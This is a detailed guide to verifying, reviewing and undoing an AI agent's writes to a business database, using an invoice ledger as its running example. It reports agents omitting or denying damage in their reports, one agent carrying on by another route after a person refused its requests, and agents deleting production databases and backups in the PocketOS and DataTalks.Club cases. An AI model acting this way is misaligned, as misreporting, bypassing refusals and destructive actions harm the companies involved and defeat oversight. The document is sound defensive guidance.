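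If the source is a database table, the database may be able to show its earlier state. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a system that lets users query a table as it was at a given time within a recent window, such as 24 hours, and keep named snapshots for longer. A program could then compare the agent's entry with the table as it was when the agent read it, and separately list any later changes to the table.

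### Comparing the whole database before and after a run

Reconciling the ledger with incoming invoices checks only the invoice table. If the agent also changed a supplier's bank details, all four queries could return no rows while the next payment goes to the wrong account. Finding such a change requires a state difference, which is a list of all changes between the database before a run and the database after it.

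*Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents that work through business APIs, calculates this difference from an earlier and a later copy of each table. A row counts as inserted if its primary key (its unique identifier) appears only in the later copy, deleted if the key appears only in the earlier copy, and updated if the key appears in both but the contents differ. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) doesn't need the two copies because its triggers redirect the agent's writes to a separate table, which therefore lists the changes. The triggers also label each write with its session and operation, which distinguishes the agent's writes from everyone else's.

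Such comparisons find faults that other checks miss. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on 555 customer-management tasks at Salesforce. In one case, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply to the customer, its actions and their order all passed inspection. Only the check of the final data showed the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. For four of the systems tested, judging by the reply alone gave success rates 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher than applying every check. Some of that gap comes from checks on the agents' actions, so it doesn't measure what state comparison alone would find.

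A state difference shows what changed, not whether the change was correct. Test designers can prepare the correct final state for each task, but a business needs a list of permitted changes. For the invoice agent, the list might allow one new ledger row for each received invoice, with the supplier's number and amount, plus the approval and notification that the company's business rules create for it. Any other change is an error, including a write to a table not named in the task.

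Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built a system that makes this comparison before the changes become permanent (*Beyond Approved Actions*, 2026). In their example, the company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent's SQL makes only that change, but a database trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved. The system runs the SQL in a transaction and keeps the transaction open while other triggers record every write to the observed tables, including those caused by the first trigger. It compares these records with the approved changes, finds the extra notification and cancels the whole transaction, so the invoice stays pending. It also blocks the commit if it can't establish that its records are complete.

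The researchers tested it on twelve business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, having defined the permitted changes for each in advance. They ran each task correctly and with injected faults, such as a missing write, a repeated write or an altered value. The system accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 that would have left a wrong result. A simpler safeguard, which discarded a run only if a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 and discarded 12 runs in which a repeated call had left the data correct.

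In a separate test on three database tasks, a filter that read the agent's SQL blocked all nine unapproved writes visible in the text. It missed all 27 faults caused by triggers because the SQL itself was unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues' system rejected them all.

These perfect scores depend on a correct list. In a larger test of 206 tasks, the researchers used the saved results of correct runs as the list, but a business has no such results for new invoices. The list also can't come from the agent, since the agent would then be approving its own work. For a bulk run, a program has to derive the list from the received invoices and the company's rules, so this check needs the same independent source as any other reconciliation.

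The method also has practical drawbacks. The system locks the tables it is monitoring until it commits or cancels the transaction, so other writers have to wait. That may be acceptable for one update but not for an entire day's invoice entry. Cancelling the transaction also can't undo a payment or recall an email that has already gone out. For these, the system can only check the result afterwards and stop the steps that depend on it.

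Comparing two copies of the data shows only net changes, so it misses a row that the agent created and then deleted. A record of each write would include both steps. A comparison that covers only some records can also miss lasting damage. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, the main measure covered only records the researchers had marked. In one task, agents had to fix a failing report on orders. In 19 of 612 trials, they deleted production orders without affecting any marked record, so the main measure counted no loss.

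### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

Under the auditing standard AS 1105, asking a company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. AUASB gives similar guidance on using answers alone to rule out a serious error in the accounts. Asking an agent what it changed produces the same kind of evidence, although it would take much less work than comparing records with their source.

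Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu measured how useful agents' reports would have been. Their scoring program used the state difference, not the agent's account. Before the experiment, they deliberately damaged each database system to confirm that the program could detect it. They could therefore compare what the agents reported with what had changed.

In the main set, 739 trials caused damage, and at least 149 of them (20.2%) ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had used up its 15 turns. The agent wrote a report in each of the other 616 damaging trials, but in at least 26 of those reports it left out the change or denied it.

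The program initially flagged 49 reports as omitting or denying the change. The researchers read all of them and found that 23 were accurate. One of these correctly named a dropped table and then added that another table was untouched. The researchers didn't reread the reports that the program passed, and the program accepted any report that contained the name of the changed object. A report that named the right table but gave the wrong number of deleted rows could therefore pass, so the figures are minimums.

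The models were small, and a larger limit on turns would probably have produced more reports. The researchers also made the corrected count after seeing their results, and the original count (23.3%) was below the threshold they had set in advance for confirming misreporting. The study therefore doesn't show that agents usually misreport damage. Most of the written reports at least named what had changed. But a run that stops halfway is especially likely to leave the data in disorder, and in this study such runs were also the most likely to leave no report. The researchers advise comparing the states of the database when deciding what to restore.

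### Wrong sources, inferred values and shared mistakes

A record can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong. For example, if a fraudster sends an invoice for goods nobody ordered and the agent enters it correctly, every comparison passes. According to AUASB's guidance, even an independent source may be unreliable, for instance if it lacks the necessary knowledge. A new paragraph of AS 1105 requires auditors to find out where a company's external electronic information came from, and to test either whether the company altered it or the controls that protect it. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to PCAOB (2025).

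The usual solution is to check the record against another source. Before paying an invoice, many companies compare it with the purchase order and the record of delivery, which a fraudster's invoice would lack. This helps only if the documents have separate origins, so an agent that enters invoices shouldn't also be able to create purchase orders.

Some fields have no source to compare with. An invoice may not include a due date, and it never includes which of the customer's budgets to charge, so the agent infers these values. A program can recalculate some of them, for example by adding the supplier's agreed payment period to the invoice date. Choosing the budget takes judgement, so the best the company can do is mark the value as inferred and have a person check a sample. Reconciliation can't confirm the budget, so a report that "all fields match" should list the fields it covered.

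A more serious objection concerns invoices that arrive only as scans. To compare the amounts, a second reader, often another language model, has to read each document again. If the two readers make independent mistakes, the check is very effective. The invoice agent entered 15 of the day's 990 amounts wrongly, about 1.5%. A second reader with the same error rate would misread one of those 15 invoices only about once every four days, and the error would pass only if both readers produced the same wrong amount. But if the checker is the same model, a smudged digit may mislead it in the same way. If it repeated half of the agent's mistakes, seven or eight wrong amounts a day would pass as confirmed.

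The same problem can affect completeness. Suppose the agent missed 30 invoices because its code skipped part of a page. If the checking program fetches invoices with the same code, its list lacks the same 30, and the comparison finds nothing missing. The company can reduce this risk by taking the checker's list from a source as different as possible from the agent's, such as the mail system's own register, the supplier's data file or a monthly statement. If only a scan exists, a different model reading the original image is better than the same model reading the text the agent extracted. The company can also insert a few invoices with known errors into a test run, as Kaya and colleagues did with their databases, to see whether the checker finds them.

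The remaining objection is the amount of work involved, which depends mainly on the form of the source. AS 1105 gives automation as one reason to examine every item instead of a sample. If both sides are tables, a database can easily compare 1,000 invoices, and even 200,000 rows are manageable. Comparing a whole database before and after each run takes more work, but a program doesn't have to compare every field. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on 507 business cases, first checks whether the final database differs from the expected one, and only then looks for the fields responsible. A company could similarly calculate a fingerprint for each block of rows and compare individual rows only in blocks whose fingerprints differ.

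Scanned documents take much longer to check. At one minute per invoice, reading all 1,020 by hand would take 17 hours, which would largely defeat the purpose of using an agent. A second model would take less staff time, but at an error rate of 1.5% it would misread about 15 correct invoices a day, and someone would have to check each one. A sensible compromise is to match every invoice by supplier and number, compare every amount that is available as data, and reread only the scans for large sums or new suppliers.

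## Human review of an agent's writes

A ledger entry can match its invoice in every field even when the company shouldn't pay that invoice. The goods may have arrived broken, or the supplier may have agreed by phone to halve the bill. The clerk who deals with that supplier knows this, but comparing records won't reveal it because no table contains it. Podala Narasimha, whose framework consists mostly of automatic controls, accepts that rules can block actions known to be harmful but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

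A human reviewer can also be held accountable for the decision. If the company pays a fraudster, its auditors will ask who approved the invoice and why, so an employee who has to sign for a batch has a reason to check it carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this some support, noting that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

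### Approving a batch before it commits

Approval in advance starts with a dry run. A program other than the agent executes the statements in a transaction, records every change and then rolls it back.

Nobody reads 1,080 rows with care, so the reviewer needs a summary. For the invented day with 1,020 invoices, and without a unique key on the ledger, it might look like this:

| What the reviewer sees | Value |
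|---|---|
| Task as originally given | Enter today's supplier invoices |
| Invoices received | 1,020 |
| Rows to add | 1,080 |
| Rows to change or delete | 0 |
| Rows that repeat an invoice | 80 |
| Rows with no invoice | 10 |
| Invoices with no row | 30 |
| Extremes | The ten largest and ten smallest amounts, with scans |
| Examples | Ten rows picked at random, with scans |

The reviewer can tell in under a minute that this batch isn't ready. The counts reveal 120 of the day's 135 errors. The other 15 are wrong amounts, some of which may show up among the extreme values, since a lost decimal point turns £420.00 into £42,000.

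Many approval prompts show too little for a reviewer to judge what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. An SQL statement is just as hard to judge if the prompt doesn't show how many rows it will change.

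Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the presentation matters. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent had built the attached file from raw invoice rows. Each participant saw one of four versions of the prompt:

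| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. With only 20 people per version, the gain from the last step may be due to chance. With the best prompt, participants still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they rejected legitimate requests more often.

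### Holding areas and the right to release

A reviewer may take hours to respond, so the batch should wait in a separate holding table. Approved records then move to the ledger.

IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes how a cleaning company reviews an agent's writes. Employees upload forms for completed jobs, and an agent decides whether each form updates an existing record or needs a new one. A wrong decision could overwrite a good record and affect what the company pays out. Consultant CJ Combs therefore added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer and looks for duplicates and signs of overwriting. If it finds a problem, an employee receives a notification and can undo the mistake. This saves the employee a lot of reading, but a person is unlikely to see any error that the second agent misses.

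Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, does something similar on a far larger scale. Its sales agent reads emails and call transcripts overnight and proposes updates to the records of possible deals. Gong, Shu and Joshi explain in *How an AI CRM System Generated 1M+ Recommendations While Maintaining Data Integrity* that agents store these proposals in a shared structure instead of writing directly to the fields. Each proposal cites the lines it came from. The system produces 1.04 million proposals a month for 13,000 sellers, or 80 each, which is about four per working day. A seller can read four proposals properly and already knows the customer. The company reports a 75% reduction in time spent on manual updates but doesn't say how many wrong proposals sellers accepted.

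A holding area can cause duplicates. If the agent looks for an existing invoice only in the ledger, it won't find one that is waiting for approval and may enter it again. The lookup has to cover both the ledger and the holding area.

The approval should also apply to one exact batch. Otherwise, if a reviewer approves 1,000 rows at noon and the agent adds 80 more five minutes later, the new rows could be released without review. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a fingerprint of the requested action and makes the approval expire. For a batch, the release program can compute a fingerprint from all the rows, save it with the approval, and refuse the release if the fingerprint has changed. Approvals should expire because the ledger keeps changing too. A clerk may have entered one of the invoices by hand since the approval, so the program should check for duplicates again as it releases the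 batch.

None of this works if the agent can approve its own batch. Accountants call the remedy separation of duties: whoever enters a record must not be the one who releases it. The database can enforce this by letting the agent's account add rows to the holding table but not to the ledger, and by reserving the release procedure for the reviewer:

```sql
GRANT INSERT ON invoices_pending TO invoice_writer;
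REVOKE EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE release_batch FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE release_batch TO invoice_reviewer;
```

The second line is easy to forget. By default, PostgreSQL allows every account, including the agent's, to run a new procedure. It is also useful to have different people write the agent's instructions and approve the result. An employee who does both will probably miss their own misunderstandings in the instructions.

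These permissions also make a refusal final, because an agent that can't write to the ledger has no other way to make the change. Without them, a refusal often doesn't stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another approach.

### How much reviewers notice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to invoice checking. Its 2,784 participants saw tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of the errors when spotting them required applying a rule from the instructions. A bonus for the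 most accurate tenth made no difference, but people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

These participants had reason to stay alert, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. The invoice agent gets about 1.5% of its amounts wrong, so a clerk would see dozens of correct ones between errors and could easily start approving them out of habit.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid users by replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though the testers who reached 50 may have been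 the ones who approved requests fastest. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and developers who are may be more careful. Still, the test design alone is unlikely to explain such a low refusal rate.

Reviewers don't necessarily pay more attention when they receive fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the requests for these seven. In another group, a model screened the actions and passed on only ten, including all seven that were out of task, and people approved 46%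 of the requests for the seven. A third group set their own rules beforehand and mostly chose to have the agent ask. They approved 67% of the out-of-task requests they then received. The researcher defined the task, so some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it. For a ledger, though, an action outside the task is a problem even if the reviewer likes it.

Professionals probably do better than these volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy gave up their own judgement for wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared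 with 9.0% for the general public. An accounts clerk who has handled the same suppliers for years is closer to the experts than to the volunteers, but no study cited here tested such clerks on a thousand nearly correct rows.

Changing how reviewers check may help more than using better reviewers. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on the design of number entry, cites experiments in which checking by eye left 30 times as many errors as entering the data twice. For the invoices, the reviewer would type the amount from the scan without seeing the agent's figure, and a program would compare the two. The reviewer would then have no suggestion to agree with, and would do the same work whether the agent was right or wrong. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants who had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures than those who didn't.

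*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a research project that combined double entry with separation of duties. A laboratory supervisor confirmed and corrected every mismatch. Mismatches affected between 0.02% and 2.12% of values at the four sites before correction, and none afterwards. Mistakes shared by both entries would not have appeared as mismatches.

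### Checking a sample after the commit

Double entry of every invoice would cancel much of the benefit of having an agent, so many companies will check only a sample. If a share p of the rows is faulty and the reviewer checks n rows at random, the chance of missing every fault is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the rows are faulty, a reviewer needs to check about 3/p rows to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same rule to work out how many AI drafts someone must check before trusting the rest.

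On the invented day, 105 of the 1,080 rows are faulty, but a reviewer who compares single rows with their invoices can detect only the 10 without an invoice and the 15 with a wrong amount. The other 80 are repeats, which pass because each matches a real invoice. With 25 detectable faults, p is 2.3%. A sample of 30 rows contains none of these 25 about half the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer has to check about 128 rows, which takes roughly two hours at a minute each. If the reviewer notices only 82% of the detectable faults in the sample, the same chance requires 157 rows.

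A sample of 128 rows contains about three of the 25 faulty rows on average, so a reviewer who spots them still has to find the cause and the other 22. People also tend to overestimate what a clean sample proves. If 30 sampled rows contain no faults, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 9.5%, so this batch could still contain about 100 faulty rows.

A reviewer can catch many more errors with the same effort by sampling the incoming invoices and looking up every ledger row for each one. This reveals missing and repeated entries as well as wrong amounts. Together these errors affect 125 of the 1,020 invoices, assuming that no invoice has two, so a sample of 23 gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected invoice. The only errors this check cannot find are the 10 ledger rows without an invoice. A company that already matches every invoice by number can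 leave missing entries, repeated entries, and rows without an invoice to the matching program and use its sample to check the amounts.

Sampling by risk focuses review on rows that are more likely to be wrong or where an error would cost more. Suppose 110 rows come from new suppliers or involve large sums, and they contain 6 of the 15 wrong amounts because the agent misreads unfamiliar layouts more often. A reviewer who checks these rows and the 10 with unmatched keys would see 16 of the 25 visible faults in 120 rows. A random sample of the same size would contain about three.

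Older research on data entry found a similar advantage. In *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, electronic filters selected suspicious questionnaire entries for checking. For the respondent's age, 11 of 416 selected entries were wrong, compared with 1 of 800 chosen at random. For the number of children, 12 of 223 selected entries were wrong, compared with 9 of 800 chosen at random. For age at marriage, the filter produced many false alarms and had no clear advantage.

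Risk rules only find the errors their authors expected, so part of the sample should stay random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the payment error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review, which made up for some of what the AI had missed.

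### A second model as reviewer

A model can check every row without fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed. But the check missed the other 11%, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

A model can check less thoroughly when its prompt understates the error rate. Lijo had a model review short briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt understated the rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment covered one model, with explicit costs for checking and for errors. The obvious precaution is to let a program decide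 which rows the model has to check, and to record that the model checked them.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is:

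effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ, the average correlation between their errors, was 0.56 for these models, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing different providers barely helped, since the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Google models. Smaller open-weight models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones. Adding five of them to a vote of six leading models raised the majority's accuracy on these pairs from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

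Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Neither study tested models on scanned invoices, where a smudge might mislead all of them or only one. A company can test this by having both models read a few hundred invoices whose amounts people have already confirmed and counting how often the models make the same mistake.

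If any model reads a different amount from the others, a person should look at the scan rather than accept the majority reading. A weaker model can then be useful if it differs from the others, although each of its mistakes takes up a minute of the reviewer's time.

### Choosing between approval and a sample

If a company with 2,000 agent runs a day required a half-minute approval for each one, reviews would take almost 17 hours of work daily, and reviewers would soon be approving requests without reading them. Asking for approval every time is still tempting. In Yan's study, participants who could choose between "allow", "ask" and "never" picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

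Lijo's model of checking offers a way to decide where a person's time is worth spending. Checking pays if the error rate is higher than:

time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it now)

Suppose a reviewer takes one minute on average to check an amount and five minutes to fix a wrong one. If a missed error takes half an hour of work later, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 4%. If it takes ten hours, checking saves time above 0.17%. The invoice agent's error rate of 1.5% is between these thresholds, so the reviewer should check the large invoices and leave most of the small ones to the sample. This calculation requires the error rate, which the company can learn only by checking.

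Approval in advance makes the most sense when a mistake would be harmful and hard to reverse. Such writes include changes to a supplier's bank details, deletions, updates to many existing records, and writes that send payments or emails. A new agent's first batches and any run that has set off an alarm also warrant approval. Salesforce applies a similar idea to individual fields by letting customers allow automatic updates to less sensitive ones first.

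Ordinary invoice entries are easy to correct until the company pays them, so they can go into the ledger without individual approval, provided that a reviewer sees each batch's summary and checks the sample before the company pays it. The reviewer then makes one decision a day on the whole batch. People may take such a decision more seriously than a stream of small ones. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of single requests rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

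## Undoing a bad batch

Some bad batches will pass every check, and the damage then depends on how much of the batch the company can undo. Unlike the checks, recovery doesn't require anyone to foresee the mistake. A copy of yesterday's ledger is equally useful whether the cause was a misread column, a planted instruction or a clerk's error.

In *Remediation*, software engineer Jack Vanlightly argues that anyone building an agent should plan for recovery as well as prevention, and be wary of leaving the repair to the agent. In one of his examples, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and destroyed the files by moving them to a place that didn't exist. When the user asked the agent to reverse this, the repair failed because the agent still assumed the folder existed and looked for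 the files there.

### Returning to an earlier moment

PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* explains how the log that a database keeps for crash recovery can also restore it to an earlier state. The administrator makes a base backup by copying all the database files, and archives the log from then on. To recover, the administrator restores the base backup and has the server replay the log up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the agent's run. This can restore the database to any moment since the base backup, though the replay can take a while if the backup is old.

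The administrator has to set up log archiving in advance, because PostgreSQL doesn't archive its log by default. PostgreSQL archives the log in segments, normally of 16 MB, and only when a segment is complete. On a quiet system, the latest changes can therefore exist only on the server for a long time, unless the administrator sets a time limit.

A replica, a second server that continuously copies the first, can take over if the first fails. It can't replace a backup because it copies bad writes along with good ones, according to the documentation for Pigsty, a PostgreSQL distribution. Some companies deliberately delay a replica, by six hours for example, but this helps only if someone notices the error within that time.

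The main drawback of a point-in-time restore is that it applies to the entire server. If the agent's run ended at 10:00 and someone discovers the problem at 16:00, restoring the server to its state before the run also removes six hours of everyone else's orders, payments and corrections. Oracle's *Flashback Technologies Features* lists a way to return a single table to an earlier time, but this would still remove every valid invoice added to the table after the run.

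It is usually better to restore the old state on a second server and copy the original versions of the damaged records from there. This works well for rows that the agent deleted or overwrote. If the agent inserted surplus rows, there is nothing to copy back, and the old state only helps to identify which rows are new.

### Recovery in the Kaya study

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu tested recovery on the scripted mistakes they had used to compare permissions. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* gives these results for the default accounts:

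| Database | Mistakes causing permanent loss without preparation | Mistakes causing permanent loss with minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The minimum backup for each database followed its vendor's documentation. For PostgreSQL it was a base backup with an archived log, for MySQL and MariaDB an export of the data plus a log of later changes, and for SQLite a copy of the database file. The one extra loss on MySQL and MariaDB occurred when a transaction dropped a table and was then rolled back. Both systems commit before dropping a table, so the rollback did not restore the table.

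The zeros are good evidence that the vendors' instructions work. They don't measure how much legitimate data a restore would lose, because the researchers made the backup right after filling the database and no legitimate writes followed. In a real business, restoring a copy of an SQLite file would remove everything written since the copy was made.

The figures without preparation may also understate recovery on MySQL, which keeps a log of changes by default. The researchers cleared that log before each trial, and a server with its full history might have recovered more. Even a successful restore can leave unwanted changes in place. One scripted mistake created an administrator account, which survived on MySQL and MariaDB because the export covered only the application's data.

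### Delayed deletion

Some databases keep deleted data for a while without any preparation. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot of a table before anyone empties or drops it. In the trials with live agents, these snapshots undid 82 of 83 losses. The other loss came from an update, and Cassandra takes no snapshot before updates or row deletions.

By default, ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, and an administrator can restore it until then. It has no comparable way to undo emptying a table, deleting rows or updating them, so 33 of the 83 ClickHouse losses in Kaya and colleagues' recovery tests were permanent. The team added these tests after seeing its first results, and ran them only seconds after each mistake. A company's monitor that checks for problems every 15 minutes may report a dropped table after the eight minutes have passed.

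A business application can similarly mark a row as deleted and remove it weeks later. The delay has to cover every way of deleting data, as the PocketOS case of April 2026 showed. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem in the test environment and deleted a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. PocketOS founder Jer Crane, quoted by ITPro, said that one API call deleted the production database and all backups on the volume.

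Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made on its dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect at once. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane got his data back within 30 minutes of reaching Railway's chief executive, but that the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway now delays API deletions by 48 hours too, and has added a delay for backups.

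DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, lost its production database on 26 February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by founder Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how he had Anthropic's Claude Code manage his cloud infrastructure with a tool called Terraform. While cleaning up duplicate infrastructure it had created by mistake, the agent ran a command that destroyed the production system, including the database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had never fully tested his backups, so he now has a program that restores the latest one to a new database every night and runs a query on it.

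### Why surplus records are harder to undo

In both cases, the provider could restore the data after the customer could no longer see its own backups. Not every provider will have a copy to restore, so a company should keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials can't delete. It should also test its restores, as Grigorev now does. This advice applies whether a bad batch deletes records or adds them.

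Other features of these deletion cases don't apply to duplicate invoices. People notice a deletion quickly, so the last backup is usually recent and doesn't contain the error. Duplicate invoices are included in every nightly backup made between the error and its discovery. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the duplicates after 40, it no longer has a clean copy. Delayed deletion doesn't help either, since the agent deleted nothing.

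Removing surplus rows from a live table full of good ones is itself a bulk write. Grigorev's agent was removing duplicates when it destroyed his database. It is therefore safer to mark surplus rows as void first and delete them later, if at all.

### Reversing a single run

To undo only one run's changes, the company needs a row history that shows what each row contained before the run. Oracle offers a query that lists every committed version of a row within a chosen period. But *DBMS_FLASHBACK*, Oracle's manual for viewing and reversing past changes, states that the system must retain enough old data. To look back 24 hours, the administrator has to set the retention period to 24 hours. Even then, the database may overwrite old versions when space runs short unless the administrator guarantees their retention.

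A separate history table is more practical for errors that may go unnoticed for weeks. Before every change, a trigger copies the old version of the row and the run number into this table. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC makes a similar suggestion in IT Brew, recommending scripts for critical changes. Such a script can create an "undo file" with the original state or the exact operation that restores it.

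The reversal then works through the run's changes from last to first. It voids rows that the run added, writes back the old values of rows that it changed, and reinserts rows that it deleted. For the invoice agent, which only adds rows, this takes one statement:

```sql
UPDATE invoices i
SET status = 'void'
FROM surplus s
WHERE s.invoice_id = i.id
  AND i.run_id = 812
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM payments p WHERE p.invoice_id = i.id
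  );
```

`surplus` is the list of wrong rows found by comparison with the source items. Without it, the statement would also void the run's correct invoices. The last condition excludes invoices the company has already paid. Someone should pause payments before running the statement, and check the number of affected rows before committing.

### When later records build on the run

A bad batch is simple to reverse only while nobody has used the records. Suppose the agent changes an invoice's due date from 30 November to 30 December, and a clerk then corrects it to 15 December. Restoring 30 November would erase the clerk's correction. The version numbers used to guard against outdated writes can reveal this conflict, but a person still has to decide which date is right.

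Oracle's reversal procedure takes a list of transactions and looks for later ones that depend on them. A dependency exists if a later transaction changed the same row. It also exists if the agent deleted a record and someone has since entered it again under the same key, as TechTarget's *How to perform Oracle Flashback Transaction Queries* explains. The administrator can choose between four responses:

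| Option | Effect when later transactions depend on the bad ones |
|---|---|
| `NOCASCADE` (default) | Stops with an error |
| `CASCADE` | Also reverses the dependent transactions, newest first |
| `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` | Reverses only the rows without a conflict |
| `NOCASCADE_FORCE` | Reverses the listed transactions and ignores the rest |

None of these options is a complete solution. `CASCADE` can remove a clerk's good work along with the agent's errors, and `NONCONFLICT_ONLY` leaves part of the bad run in place. The forced option can fail if its result would break a constraint, according to Oracle's error-message entry *OCI-55511*. The procedure doesn't commit its changes, so the administrator can inspect them and roll them back. If the agent entered each invoice in a separate transaction, the list of transactions to undo for one day would have more than 1,000 entries.

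The database also can't detect dependencies that it doesn't record. If a manager postponed an order because the ledger showed too much debt, reversing the bad writes won't place that order.

### Cancelling an entry without erasing it

Many companies forbid erasing ledger entries so that auditors can trace every change. They correct an error with a compensating entry, a new record that cancels the old one. If the agent entered a £4,200 invoice twice, a compensating entry for −£4,200 corrects the amount owed, and both the duplicate and the correction remain visible. Vanlightly recommends the same principle for data systems in general, using append-only logs in which later entries retract earlier ones.

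The table's constraints have to allow compensating entries. A rule that amounts must be positive would reject a compensating entry, and so would a unique key on supplier and invoice number if the entry reused the original's values. Each compensating entry needs its own invoice number and a reference to the entry it cancels. A unique key on that reference prevents the same entry from being cancelled twice, which matters if an agent or script might retry a correction.

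Compensating entries correct the totals but not the row counts. On the day the agent wrote 1,080 rows, cancelling the 80 repeats and the 10 rows without an invoice would add 90 rows, bringing the count to 1,170. Any later comparison has to account for cancelled pairs, or it will list the same 90 errors again.

### Twelve duplicates already paid

Suppose the company discovers the 80 repeats three working days later, after paying 12 of them. The statement above voids the other 68. Restoring the whole ledger to the morning of the run would make things worse, because it would also erase the records of the 12 payments, even though the suppliers would still have the money.

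The company can enter compensating records for the 12 invoices so that the ledger shows the suppliers owe it money. Somebody still has to ask each supplier for a refund or agree with them to deduct the sum from the next invoice. A supplier may be slow to respond, dispute the claim or have gone out of business. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a rollback product for agents, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

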